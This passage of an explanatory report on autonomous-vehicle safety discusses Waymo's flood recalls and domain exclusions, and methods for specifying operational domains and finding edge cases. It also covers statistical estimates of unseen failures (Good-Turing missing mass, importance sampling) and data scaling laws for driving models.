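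Waymo tightened the specification the same day by excluding more of the times and places with an elevated risk of a flooded, higher-speed road. It enforced the change through weather-related controls and new maps. The change reached every affected vehicle on 20 April, four days before the company's safety board decided on a recall, which covered 3,791 vehicles. No retrained model could have been ready so quickly, and this speed is the best practical argument for exclusions. The recall notice described the new limits as an interim remedy, with a final one still in development. NHTSA's reply of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), marked the remedy "not supplied" and required an amended report.

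The new limits failed in Atlanta on 20 May. More than two inches of rain fell during the afternoon rush hour, and an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road and got stuck. Waymo, which used National Weather Service alerts to guide its operations during floods, told reporters that the car had reached the water before the service issued any flash flood alert (Claims Journal, 2026). The company later said that only one car had needed recovery and that "a handful" of others were temporarily held up, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

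Waymo's interim measure restricted where and when its cars could drive, while the company was still working on how they should react to water. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* blurs these two remedies by concluding in its headline that "the software patch didn't work". The Atlanta incident is evidence about the restriction, not about a repaired driving system. The restriction failed because one of the signals it relied on came later than the flood. It may also have been too narrow, since Waymo had written it for higher-speed roads and the car got stuck on a street in Midtown Atlanta.

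The exclusion may have reduced p even though it failed once. Measuring the reduction would require a count of the flooded roads it kept the cars away from in the month between the two accidents, which the recall notice doesn't give. If official alerts came before the car reached the water in four out of five cases, relying on them would remove 80% of the encounters. The other 20% would still depend on what the car does when it detects water.

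No filing naming a final remedy appears to have become public by early December 2026. The cars did stop for water in San Francisco on 18 November, when a storm flooded two lanes of Oak Street. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo car halted in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes still passable. A passenger elsewhere in the city described spending an hour and a half in a car that pulled over about ten times. New software could explain this behavior, but the cars could equally have always behaved this way on slower city streets, because the recall concerned only higher-speed ones. Either way, a car that stops at the boundary of its specified domain can create a new hazard for everyone behind it.

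Waymo's troubles with freeway construction zones make a useful comparison, because a car can identify a freeway from its map well before reaching it. After cars had entered closed construction zones and kept driving at speed, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on the software. It began to lift the restriction on 25 June, with updates to improve how the cars recognise these zones and slow down in them, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In November California temporarily barred the cars from its freeways after several incidents, including one in which three cars entered an active construction zone. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November that Waymo was recalling all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, partly because some had entered closed freeway lanes. An exclusion with a clear boundary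 can bring p close to zero while it lasts, but it does not improve f, so the risk depends on f again once the operator lifts the exclusion.

### The service an exclusion costs

Waymo suspended service in San Antonio in late April and had not resumed it when the Atlanta car got stuck a month later. After that accident, the company also paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. It resumed service in Atlanta after a week. On the day of the Oak Street flood in November, Waymo stopped carrying passengers throughout the Bay Area for the rest of the day. Five days later it paused there again, this time in advance, because forecasters expected a severe storm together with the highest tides of the year. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) also reported that city officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, so the second pause probably inconvenienced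 passengers less than an ordinary one would have.

The amount of service lost per case avoided rises steeply as the operator tries to catch the last few cases. Suppose some streets in a city are flooded for ten hours a year, and official alerts are in force for 200 hours a year, including eight of those ten. A company that pauses for every alert loses 25 hours of service for each flooded hour it avoids. To catch the remaining two hours, it pauses whenever the forecast mentions heavy rain, which is 900 hours a year. The additional 700 hours avoid two flooded hours, at 350 hours of lost service each. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds wherever the only timely warning is crude.

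A car that could reliably tell deep water from a puddle, and find another route, would avoid most of those pauses, but it would need a better model or a runtime monitor. Developers therefore have to divide the same budget between exclusions and improvements to the system. An exclusion is attractive when the condition is rare, easy to recognise in advance and unimportant to customers, so excluding rain would be a poor choice in a city where it often rains heavily.

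Excluding a condition from the domain also moves some of the risk elsewhere. People who can't get a driverless taxi in a storm may drive themselves, and R for the taxi fleet doesn't include their accidents.

### Specifications built from data

Several researchers have tried to describe the domain better instead of narrowing it. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) starts from the data that an aircraft component may receive. Its method uses a list of parameters with their permitted ranges and, where relevant, the frequencies of different values. The parameters describe the surroundings, the operation of the aircraft and the health of the system, so a worn or broken sensor counts as a condition too. The method sorts data into categories, each with different requirements for training,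 testing and the design of the surrounding system.

*Nominal* data lie inside the domain and *outliers* lie outside it. An *edge case*, in this paper's narrow sense, has exactly one parameter at the end of its permitted range. A *corner case* lies where the limits of several parameters meet. *Inliers* look normal only because of a mistake, such as a wrong unit. *Novelty*, the most interesting category here, covers data that satisfy every listed parameter but that a correct description would have excluded by including at least one more. The drone at dusk would be an example if its detector did not work in that light.

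Kaakai and colleagues apply the categories to a component used during take-off. The specification allows speeds up to Mach 0.4, but heavily loaded cargo aircraft can exceed that. Either the designers meant to exclude these aircraft, or they missed a requirement and will discover only in operation that the limit has to rise to, say, Mach 0.5. The specification also includes airports as low as 1,300 feet below sea level. There are too few recorded take-offs from airports below sea level to train on, so the designers restrict the model to sea level and above. The paper distinguishes the speed limit, which depends on what aircraft actually do, from the altitude limit, which depends on the available data.

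The example consists of a diagram and some reasoning, and the paper does not test a trained model. The categories cannot be used to identify which data are novel, because a novel point looks nominal to someone who checks only the listed parameters until the missing parameter is found.

Christensen and colleagues derive the domain from recordings instead of asking experts to write it. Each recording is a point whose coordinates are measurements such as altitude or wind speed. The program places a smooth bump on every point that belongs in the domain. The height αᵢ(x) of each bump is 1 at its centre and falls towards 0 with distance. The program then combines the heights into a single degree of membership:

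α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

If a new condition lies near two recordings whose bumps have heights of 0.6 and 0.5 at that point, its membership is 1 − 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.8. The condition counts as inside the domain if its membership reaches a threshold. The program uses held-back recordings to set this threshold so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of valid conditions. Users can also supply points that must stay outside. If one of these points has too high a membership, the program narrows the bumps that contribute most until the point is safely outside.

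A domain built from recorded data can reflect relationships between conditions that nobody specified. Suppose a shuttle's logs contain only hot, dry days and cold, wet ones. Separate ranges for rain and temperature would also allow a hot, wet day, even though the logs contain none. A region built closely around the recorded days would exclude it. Christensen and colleagues tested this method on synthetic problems and a real aviation case. They also proved that, under stated assumptions, the region's volume converges to the correct value as data accumulate. The same recordings always produce the same region, whatever their order, which should help anyone who has to certify it.

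A region drawn around recordings shows where the system has operated, but the model may have failed there. Users could try to bring the region closer to the actual operating domain by marking failures as points that must stay outside it. The method then requires every condition to be either in or out, and users must resolve any conflicts before it starts. Such conflicts arise when, for example, a detector misses one pedestrian in a hundred on dark, wet streets, because the same listed conditions then contain both successes and failures. The method also ignores how often each condition occurred when it draws the boundary. People still choose what to measure, and the region can't set a limit on brightness if no one logs it.

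*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026), a technical report from the Berlin firm ITPower Solutions, focuses on how often different inputs occur. It begins with a simple classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure an accuracy of about 94%, while one who picks 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%. Both have tested properly, but a customer in Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs, would experience an accuracy of 90.7%. Either tester could have calculated this figure by weighting the accuracies for cats and dogs by the animals' real proportions.

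Wiesbrock's method does the same for a full taxonomy. Engineers enter how often each value of each attribute occurs and write formulas for how the attributes depend on one another. An algorithm then calculates the probability of every combination of values. Dependencies can change these probabilities a great deal. If it rains 10% of the time and is dark 40% of the time, it is both rainy and dark 4% of the time if the two are independent, but anywhere from 0 to 10% of the time if they are not. For 20 independent attributes with five values each, engineers would enter 80 frequencies instead of 9.5 × 10¹³ probabilities, because each attribute's fifth frequency follows from the other four.

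A tester can use the finished model to draw test cases in realistic proportions and to calculate how many are needed to support a claim such as "99.9% accurate" at a chosen confidence level. Engineers can also use it to reweight old test results or look for imbalances in training data. Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling on a driverless train that must detect obstacles on the track, with entries for the weather, the track, signals and level crossings. The demonstration shows that someone can build a manageable model of a complicated domain, but not whether the accuracy the model predicts would match that of a train in service.

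Sampling encounters in realistic proportions also has a drawback, because it can miss rare conditions that carry much of the risk. The invented shuttle has 100,750 encounters in 10,000 hours, and only 50 of them are with a person pushing a bicycle across mid-block. That condition accounts for nearly a quarter of the risk, but a realistic sample of 1,000 encounters would include it about half the time at most. Testers can deliberately run 1,000 trials of it and weight the result by its true frequency, as with the cats and dogs, but only if they have listed the condition and know roughly how often it occurs. They can get the frequency of heavy rain from weather stations, but probably nobody has counted how often a street floods before the first official warning.

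## What edge-case testing finds and how much it leaves unseen

Edge-case testing looks for situations that belong on the testers' list but are missing from it. Engineers can fix only the failures they know about, so the value of the testing depends on how much of the total risk comes from the failures it finds.

### How engineers produce edge cases

Recordings from vehicles on the road can contain situations that nobody would have invented. *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020), a blog post by Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a self-driving test car that encountered kangaroos in Australia. Its software calculated distances by assuming that an animal's feet are on the ground, which is wrong for a kangaroo in mid-hop. A single recording of a hopping kangaroo is enough to add this case to the list of situations to test.

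Language models now help with this kind of mining. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety Assurance* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) reviews a tool that searches performance logs for patterns of failure and retrieves similar scenarios from a library, and another that turns crash reports and road maps into simulations. Logs also show how often a situation occurs. But they contain only what has already happened where the vehicles drove, and a search for crashes and hard braking will miss failures that caused no harm.

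Experts can go through a vehicle's functions, ask how each could become dangerous, and list situations such as a child running out between parked cars before any vehicle has encountered them. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) feeds this kind of hazard analysis into a driving simulator to generate dangerous situations that seldom appear in road tests or logs.

Such lists can expose serious failures. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues at the University of Michigan (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on 14 basic skills. They chose skills related to collision types that account for 63.3% of reported crashes in the surrounding county. The software passed six. It never hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk in 150 simulated runs, but it collided in 79%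 of 99 runs when the pedestrian crossed elsewhere. Eight years after Tempe, a list that included a jaywalker would still have exposed a major weakness in this system. Poor vision cannot explain the difference, because the testers gave the software the true positions of everything around it.

A list of edge cases can include only what its writers imagine. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, made the same objection to closed test tracks and simulation, both of which test only "things you have thought of".

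A search program can go further because it tries combinations that no one has written down. In *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning*, Cho and Behl (2020) rewarded a program for making a simulated car fail. The program learned to fill the scene with dense fog, which disabled the car's perception and stopped it mid-drive, though an expert could have guessed that fog would cause a failure.

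The Michigan group's simulated traffic exposed a fault that was much harder to guess. When another car edged into a small roundabout, Autoware planned a new path and then froze. This happened only when the two cars were in one particular position relative to each other, so a fixed list of roundabout scenarios could easily have missed it. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after the group reported it. But a search can vary only the conditions its simulator controls, so one limited to fog and traffic will never test how a car responds to a mural on a wall.

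Language models might suggest some of the test cases that people fail to imagine. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander built a system that runs on a laptop and used it to test a simulated robot, which had to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles. One model writes a test layout, a second criticises it, and a simulator runs the revised version. If the layout causes the robot trouble, the system generates similar ones. Otherwise, it generates something different.

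Hodge and colleagues compared 512 layouts from the language models with 512 from each of two random generators, and ran every layout 50 times. The robot completed about 80% of its runs on the random layouts. It completed fewer runs and hit more obstacles on the models' layouts. The worst layout had a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point. The robot collided 89 times and ran out of time 15 times in its 50 runs on that layout.

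However, the language models explored less of the space. They usually chose the maximum number of obstacles and tiles, and arranged the obstacles in circles, lines and T-junctions. Random generation covered the room more evenly, so Hodge and colleagues recommend using both. They add that their method has no absolute measure of coverage, since its purpose is to find unknown situations. The robot was trained only on obstacles of size 1.0, but the test obstacles could be three times as large, so some failures may reflect unfamiliar layouts more than hidden weaknesses in familiar ones.

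This language model could only move obstacles and tiles, though a language model could no doubt suggest unexpected objects such as a kangaroo. A high failure rate on its layouts also can't be converted into a failure rate in service, because nobody knows how often a real robot would encounter such layouts.

### Measuring a crash rate with fewer tests

*Importance sampling* makes dangerous situations common in a test and then weights the results by their real frequency, as in Wiesbrock's example of the cats and dogs. If P(x) is the probability of situation x in ordinary traffic and q(x) is its probability in the test, each crash counts with the weight

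W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

Suppose a real driver cuts in dangerously once in 10,000 opportunities and a simulated driver does so once in ten. A crash that follows from the simulated cut-in then counts as a thousandth of a crash.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) applied this method to a simulated car that drove 400 metres of two-lane highway in each test. In ordinary simulated traffic, the car crashed in about 1.6 of every ten million tests. Measuring that rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence, requires about 30 crashes, which takes 190 million tests. The researchers trained the surrounding cars to make a hostile move at selected moments and otherwise drive normally. The test car then crashed about 20,000 times as often. After weighting the crashes, the researchers reached the same precision with an average of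 91,000 tests, about 2,100 times fewer.

They also tested a real car running Autoware on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They calculated that ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each.

An accelerated test can underestimate the crash rate if the surrounding cars are trained badly. In one version, those cars learned from the crashes they were causing at that stage of training. The crash rate rose during training, which looked like progress, but the finished test underestimated the true rate. Feng and colleagues could detect this because they had also run 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic, far too many to repeat on public roads.

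The weighted estimate is correct on average only if q(x) is above zero for every x that can both occur and cause a crash. A simulator without kangaroos gives them a probability of zero, so the estimate leaves out the crashes they would cause, however many tests the developers run. Feng and colleagues varied the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road. These are two of the six layers in a standard scheme they mention for dividing up driving scenarios, and weather belongs to another.

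After showing that the method works, the same group used it to test a whole driving system. Liu, Wang and colleagues ran Autoware.Universe for about 3,500 laps of a simulated town and estimated one crash every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. They first checked their simulated human traffic against police records. It had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan, which is good evidence that the simulated drivers are realistic on average. But the test bypassed the software's perception, so it doesn't show how well the software handles camera input. They name realistic sensor inputs as one of the main gaps between their simulation and the road.

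### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022), two members of the Michigan group, argue in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that rarity is a separate obstacle from complexity. Complexity brings the familiar *curse of dimensionality*, in which the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of attributes. They add a *curse of rarity*: the events that matter are so infrequent that most recordings contain almost no information about them.

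They support this with a small theorem about training. Each example pushes the network's weights in some direction, and training averages the pushes. Suppose only a share ρ of the examples is critical, and the pushes from the rest average out to zero but still add random noise. If ordinary and critical examples push equally hard, the average over all examples has at least 1/ρ times the variance of an average that ignores the ordinary ones. With one critical example in a million, developers would need at least a million times as much data to reach the same precision.

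Importance sampling can handle rare events, but its error can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so most earlier versions handled only simple scenes, such as one car cutting in. Deep learning can handle many variables, but it needs informative examples, which are scarce when the events of interest are rare. The 2023 method addressed this by training only on informative time steps. In one experiment it discarded 99.3% of all time steps.

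To do that, a program has to identify which moments are critical. In traffic it can estimate the danger from positions and speeds, since two cars on converging paths are close to a crash whatever they look like. No comparable measure exists for the perception failures that worry Ryan and McDermid. A street with a mural on one side would seem uncritical from positions and speeds alone, so this kind of filter would discard it. The method therefore weakens the curse for dangerous manoeuvres but does little about it for misleading appearances.

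### Two worlds with the same failure rate

However testers look for failures, they need to know how many are left. Koopman gave an example of why the number already found is a poor guide. In this example, a fleet meets one unsafe surprise per million miles. The developers drive it for a billion miles, meet about 1,000 surprises and repair the cause of each one perfectly.

In one hypothetical case, the surprises come from 100 types of failure, each occurring once in 100 million miles. Over about a billion miles of testing, the cars encounter each type about ten times. The developers fix them all, and the fleet becomes extremely safe.

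In another scenario, there are 100,000 types of surprise, and each occurs once in 100 billion miles. Surprises are just as frequent, but almost every one is new. After a billion miles, the developers have seen about 1% of the types, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

Both teams did the same amount of testing, found the same number of surprises and repaired all of them. Koopman's example has two extremes, and the cases between them are easy to calculate. If K types of surprise are equally common, each is expected to appear 1,000/K times in a billion miles, and the chance of missing any given type is e^(−1,000/K).

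| Failure types | Types met at least once | Types met exactly once | Miles between surprises after perfect repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | about 22 billion |
| 1,000 | 632 | 368 | 2.7 million |
| 10,000 | 952 | 905 | 1.1 million |
| 100,000 | 995 | 990 | 1.01 million |

The benefit of testing falls quickly as the number of edge-case types grows. If there are 1,000 types, developers find and repair nearly two thirds of them, but the fleet is still less than three times as safe. If there are more, developers find a larger number of types but improve safety by less.

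Types of real failure are unlikely to be equally common. Koopman suspects that they have a *heavy tail*, meaning that very many types, each rare, together make up a large share of failures. Suppose that 90% of surprises come from 100 common types and the other 10% from 100,000 rare ones. A billion miles of testing and repair would remove the common types and lengthen the interval between surprises from 1 million miles to 10 million. The next billion miles would produce roughly 100 surprises, nearly all of them new types, and repairing those would lengthen the interval only from 10.01 to 10.02 million miles.

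Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* concludes that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing alone. Whether it does depends partly on how serious the surprises are. The ceiling in the mixed world is 10 million miles per surprise, which may be good enough if the surprise only makes a shuttle brake for a mural, but not if it kills a pedestrian. The example also assumes that each repair removes exactly one type of surprise. A repair that removed 1,000 related types at once would raise the ceiling, but experiments would have to show whether repairs generalise this way.

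### What the test log reveals

Koopman's developers do not know how many types exist, but they can use their own log to tell the world of 100 types from the world of 100,000. Nearly every entry has several others like it if there are 100 types, but is the only one of its kind if there are 100,000.

The *missing mass* is the total probability of all the types that have not yet appeared. Here it means the chance that the next surprise will be of a new type. It can be estimated with a formula that Alan Turing devised during the Second World War while working on the Enigma codes, and that his colleague I. J. Good later published:

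M ≈ N₁ / n

N₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once, and n is the total number of surprises.

To see why it works, we can remove one surprise from the log and treat it as the next to arrive. It would be new only if its type appears exactly once in the full log. Repeating this for every entry gives N₁ new surprises out of n.

The algebra agrees. Let sᵢ be the share of all surprises that belong to type i. The chance that type i has not appeared after n surprises is (1 − sᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass is

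E[M] = Σ sᵢ (1 − sᵢ)ⁿ

The chance that type i has appeared exactly once is n sᵢ (1 − sᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over the types and dividing by n gives

E[N₁] / n = Σ sᵢ (1 − sᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

This is exactly the expected missing mass after n − 1 surprises, and in a long log one more surprise makes no practical difference. The derivation doesn't require knowing how many types there are or how common each one is.

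In Koopman's first world, N₁ is almost certainly 0, so the estimate is 0/1,000. In the second, N₁ is about 990, so the estimate is 990/1,000, and the developers can predict before repairing anything that perfect repairs will leave 99% of the surprises. In the mixed world, about 100 types appear once, so the estimate is 10%, which correctly predicts the ceiling of 10 million miles. Dividing N₁ by the number of miles driven gives the rate of surprises from unseen types directly. In the second world, that rate is 990 per billion miles, or one every 1.01 million miles.

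Böhme's *STADS* (2018), short for "software testing as species discovery", applied this estimate from ecology to software testing. Ecologists estimate how likely the next animal trapped is to belong to a new species, and Böhme does the same for the next input to a program. *STADS* reports that the formula performs close to the best possible estimator of its kind for any underlying distribution.

The estimate is rough when the log is short. If a company has recorded 20 surprises and eight are the only ones of their type, the estimate is 40%, with a standard error between 10 and 20 percentage points. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) works out the formula's squared error in detail. An estimate of zero does not prove that nothing is missing.

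### When the estimate goes wrong

The formula's most important assumption is that situations occur as often in testing as they do in service. A log from the wide, dry streets of Phoenix can be used to estimate the chance of a new type of surprise in Phoenix. Even if no type appeared only once in that log, the fleet could still meet a new one every day in a city with trams and snow. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends that any certificate based on such an estimate state the conditions under which it holds. For a vehicle, these would include the places, seasons and software version covered by the log.

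Surprises that happen together cause a less obvious error. An earlier post by Koopman lists events that can affect many vehicles at once, such as floods, unusual Halloween costumes and the change to daylight saving time. Suppose a storm floods several streets and ten cars in a fleet get into difficulty. The log now contains ten surprises of one type, so that type seems common and well sampled. Developers should count the storm once, because counting each car makes N₁ too low and the missing mass looks smaller than it is.

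Someone also has to decide which surprises belong to the same type. Suppose a shuttle brakes late for a woman pushing a bicycle, a man in a wheelchair and a child on a scooter, all crossing outside a crosswalk. N₁, the number of types seen exactly once, is zero if an engineer counts these as one type and three if the engineer counts them as three. It is most useful to define a type as whatever a single repair can remove, but engineers can check this only after making the repair. Optimistic engineers will lump surprises together, which will make it look as if little remains to be found.

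A log can contain only failures that somebody noticed. If a detector misses a cyclist who is well clear of the car, there may be no sharp braking or complaint, so the failure is never logged. The formula also gives every surprise equal weight, but risk depends on harm too, and a missing mass of 1% could contain the only type of failure that kills people.

Finally, both the software and the world have to stay the same while the log grows. Developers rarely go a billion miles without changing the model. They can re-run old situations on each retrained model, but this tests only the situations they have already recorded. Electric scooters appeared on city streets within a few years, and developers could not have estimated from earlier logs what unexpected situations they would cause.

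These conditions are demanding, but easier to check than a claim that testers have found all the edge cases. Koopman similarly recommends measuring how often testing still turns up surprises. He warns that a long stretch without any means only that finding more has become too expensive, and that developers then need some other way to deal with those that remain.

### What the next discovery costs

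Software security has far more data than driving does on how much testing it takes to find new faults. In *fuzzing*, a tool feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and records which ones make it crash. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) analysed fuzzing runs totalling more than four years of computing time on almost 300 open-source programs.

Adding machines found the same bugs much faster but exposed few additional ones. By one calculation, 512 machines would need less than a minute to find vulnerabilities that take one machine 5 hours and 40 minutes. But across 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, raising the number of machines from one to 32 in an eight-minute campaign exposed only about four more vulnerabilities. Each doubling of the number of machines added a roughly constant number of discoveries, so the number of machines needed grew exponentially with each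 further discovery. Measures of how much of a program's code the inputs reached followed the same pattern or a worse one.

Böhme and Falk simulated 512 machines by dividing the times recorded on single machines. This assumes that the machines would share their results perfectly, and real machines would do somewhat worse.

Testing can keep reducing risk from a heavy tail even when each new bug takes exponentially more testing to find. Suppose ten failure types each cause one in 1,000 surprises, ten more each cause one in 2,000, another ten each cause one in 4,000, and so on. Each doubling of the testing reveals about ten more types, so the testing needed per discovery grows exponentially, as in Böhme and Falk's data. But the new types are only half as common as the ones before, and the missing mass also halves with each doubling. Doubling the testing four times therefore cuts the remaining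 rate by a factor of 16.

In Koopman's scenario with 100,000 types of surprise, however, doubling the test from one to two billion miles nearly doubles the number of discoveries, from 995 to about 1,980, but lengthens the interval between surprises by only another 1%. The team would find many more problems while barely improving safety. The exponential law makes it hard to defend a program against hackers, because an attacker may need only one unknown vulnerability. A fleet's safety depends on the total frequency of the remaining failures and the harm they do, and a count of discoveries measures neither.

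### Proving that failures are rare

Developers can also ignore failure types altogether and measure only the total rate. If failures happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5% when rn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. So after n miles without a failure, developers can be 95% confident that the rate is below

r < 3 / n

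The bound covers both known and unknown types, and it applies equally in all of Koopman's worlds. In the world with 100,000 types, the repaired fleet would have only about a 5% chance of driving 3 million miles without a surprise. If its developers kept counting surprises, they would soon find that the repairs had achieved almost nothing.

Testing for rare, serious harm requires a great deal of driving. Human drivers in the United States have a fatal crash about once every 100 million miles. An automated fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it is no worse. That would take a hundred cars almost 14 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph.

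One fatal crash during the test raises the bound to 4.7/n. If the fleet really is 20% safer than human drivers, it needs more than 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of showing that it is safer at all. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made the standard calculation of this kind in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Feng and colleagues cite it as showing that proving human-level safety takes hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Koopman uses similar reasoning to reach his billion miles, recommending testing for three to ten times the expected distance between critical mishaps.

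Liu, Wang and colleagues put a Tesla running its Full Self-Driving software through ten track tests, five with a car turning left across its path and five with a dummy child crossing the road. The Tesla passed all ten. If the tests were drawn independently from a larger set of such situations, the failure rate across that set could still be as high as 26%. The group ran the tests to show that its procedure works on a commercial car, and ten passes are not enough to show much more.

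The mileage also counts as evidence only for the version of the software that was tested, so fixing a fault can set back the effort to prove the system safe. A developer who retrains the model after 200 million miles must either start counting again or argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old one.

### What simulation can speed up

One reply is that the heavy tail is a problem of slow sampling, which simulation can solve. If a simulator could make each of Koopman's 100,000 types of surprise occur 2,000 times as often, each would turn up once in 50 million simulated miles instead of once in 100 billion real ones. A billion simulated miles would then include each type about 20 times. Developers would still have to fix each one, but they would be as well informed as the developers in the world of 100 types.

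The reply is strong for failures made up of familiar parts. The car froze at the roundabout because of just two vehicles and an unlucky position, and a simulator can generate millions of such positions. Road testing alone might have taken years to reveal this failure. The method works here because the vehicles' positions and speeds describe the failure completely, and people know how to simulate both.

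Simulation does not reduce the amount of real-world driving that someone has to observe to find unfamiliar things. Koopman notes that a billion real miles both test how the car responds and expose it to whatever happens on roads over that distance. Driving a simulated car round one block a billion times tests its responses but provides almost none of that exposure. Simulation does make the exposure cheaper to get, because human drivers can collect recordings in ordinary cars and engineers can replay the interesting parts. However, those cars would need the same sensors as the automated fleet and would still have to cover the distance.

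The simulated inputs must also affect the model as real ones would. A rendered street that convinces a person may still not do this, because networks can use patterns in pixels that people do not see, as Ilyas and colleagues showed. A detector could therefore work on a simulated wet road and fail on a real one, or the reverse. Developers can check this by staging the same situation on a test track and in the simulator and comparing the outcomes. They have to do so for each kind of condition they rely on, since a simulator may reproduce braking distances accurately but glare badly.

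Failures from a simulator cannot be pooled with the others in the Good–Turing formula. A program that searches for crashes will find the same type repeatedly, so few types appear only once, and the formula gives a low estimate that reflects the search method rather than the road. Random draws from realistic simulated traffic avoid this problem, but they give the missing mass of the simulated world. Re-running the same scenarios after each repair provides even weaker evidence, because a program that passes a set of tests is free only of the bugs those tests can find, a problem testers call the *pesticide paradox*.

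Developers can use surprises from real roads to measure how far simulation can help. For each surprise in their log, they can check whether the simulator could have produced it before anyone knew about it. Suppose it could have produced 60 out of 100. If those 60 are representative, and the developers use the simulator to find and perfectly repair every failure of that kind, the interval between surprises will grow from 1 million miles to 2.5 million. To reduce the other 40%, they would have to add the missing objects and conditions to the simulator, and they will usually learn what those are on the road.

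## What more training data changes

After an unfamiliar situation turns up on the road, developers can add recordings of it to the training set. How much this lowers the model's failure rate depends on how many examples they add, and even more on which ones.

### The power law

When developers train a network on more examples, its error on new test data usually falls along a curve called a *power law*:

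error ≈ a · N^(−b)

N is the number of training examples. The constant a sets the height of the curve, and the exponent b sets how steeply it falls. Halving the error takes 2^(1/b) times as much data, whatever the starting point.

| Exponent b | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.4 | 6 times | 320 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 2,200 times |
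| 0.2 | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 0.1 | 1,000 times | 10 billion times |

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reported power-law curves of error against training data for translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. Better models lowered the whole curve but did not appear to change its exponent. Switching to a better model therefore reduces error as much as multiplying the training data by a fixed factor, but each further doubling of the data still reduces error by the same proportion as before.

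Measured curves often flatten, so researchers add a constant e, which is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind:

error ≈ a · N^(−b) + e

This floor may exist because nobody can predict from a picture whether the driver ahead will turn left or right, because the network is too small, or because the sensors don't record what matters.

### What driving models have gained

Researchers test driving models in two ways. An *open-loop* test compares the path the model proposes with the path a human driver took, without giving the model control. In a *closed-loop* test, the model steers a simulated car, so its errors affect the situations it must handle next.

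Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a model to turn sensor readings directly into a planned path, using up to 4 million recorded demonstrations, or about 30,000 hours of driving. Its open-loop error fell as N^(−0.188), where N is the number of demonstrations, so halving the error takes about 40 times as much data. Closed-loop results did not follow a power law. Scores for navigation and efficiency kept rising, but the gains in safety slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues suspect that small errors in the path stop mattering for safety in most scenes, and that further gains depend on which situations the data include. Their closed-loop test had only 100 scenes and did not fully match the open-loop one, so the comparison is rough.

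In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving from the chip maker NVIDIA and measured how far the predicted position was from the real one after three seconds. The fitted exponent of about 0.4 is much better than 0.188, but the curve levels off at a high error. At 8,192 hours, the average error was 0.91 metres, and the fitted formula implies that unlimited data would reduce it by less than 7%. Naumann and colleagues estimate that a further 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% would take 29,000, and 5% would take 273,000, and they add that such forecasts tend to be optimistic. A larger network reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours, so network size was part of the problem.

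Error also varied by manoeuvre, which is not visible in the average. Keeping in lane made up 91.8% of the data and lane changes 3%. With the full 8,192 hours, the error was 0.88 metres for lane keeping and 1.54 metres for lane changes, and the error for lane changes fell more slowly as data grew. Lane changes are not rare, so a crash scenario a thousandth as common could have a much larger error without visibly affecting the average.

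In closed-loop tests by Naumann and colleagues on two quiet stretches of highway, the average distance the car drove before leaving the drivable area stopped improving at about one kilometre, after 256 hours of training data. They attribute the plateau partly to imitation learning. A model that drifts slightly towards the edge of the lane gets into positions that careful human drivers seldom record, so it has few examples of how to recover, and another thousand hours of careful driving would add hardly any. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) credits the study with steady closed-loop gains, but the study does not report them.

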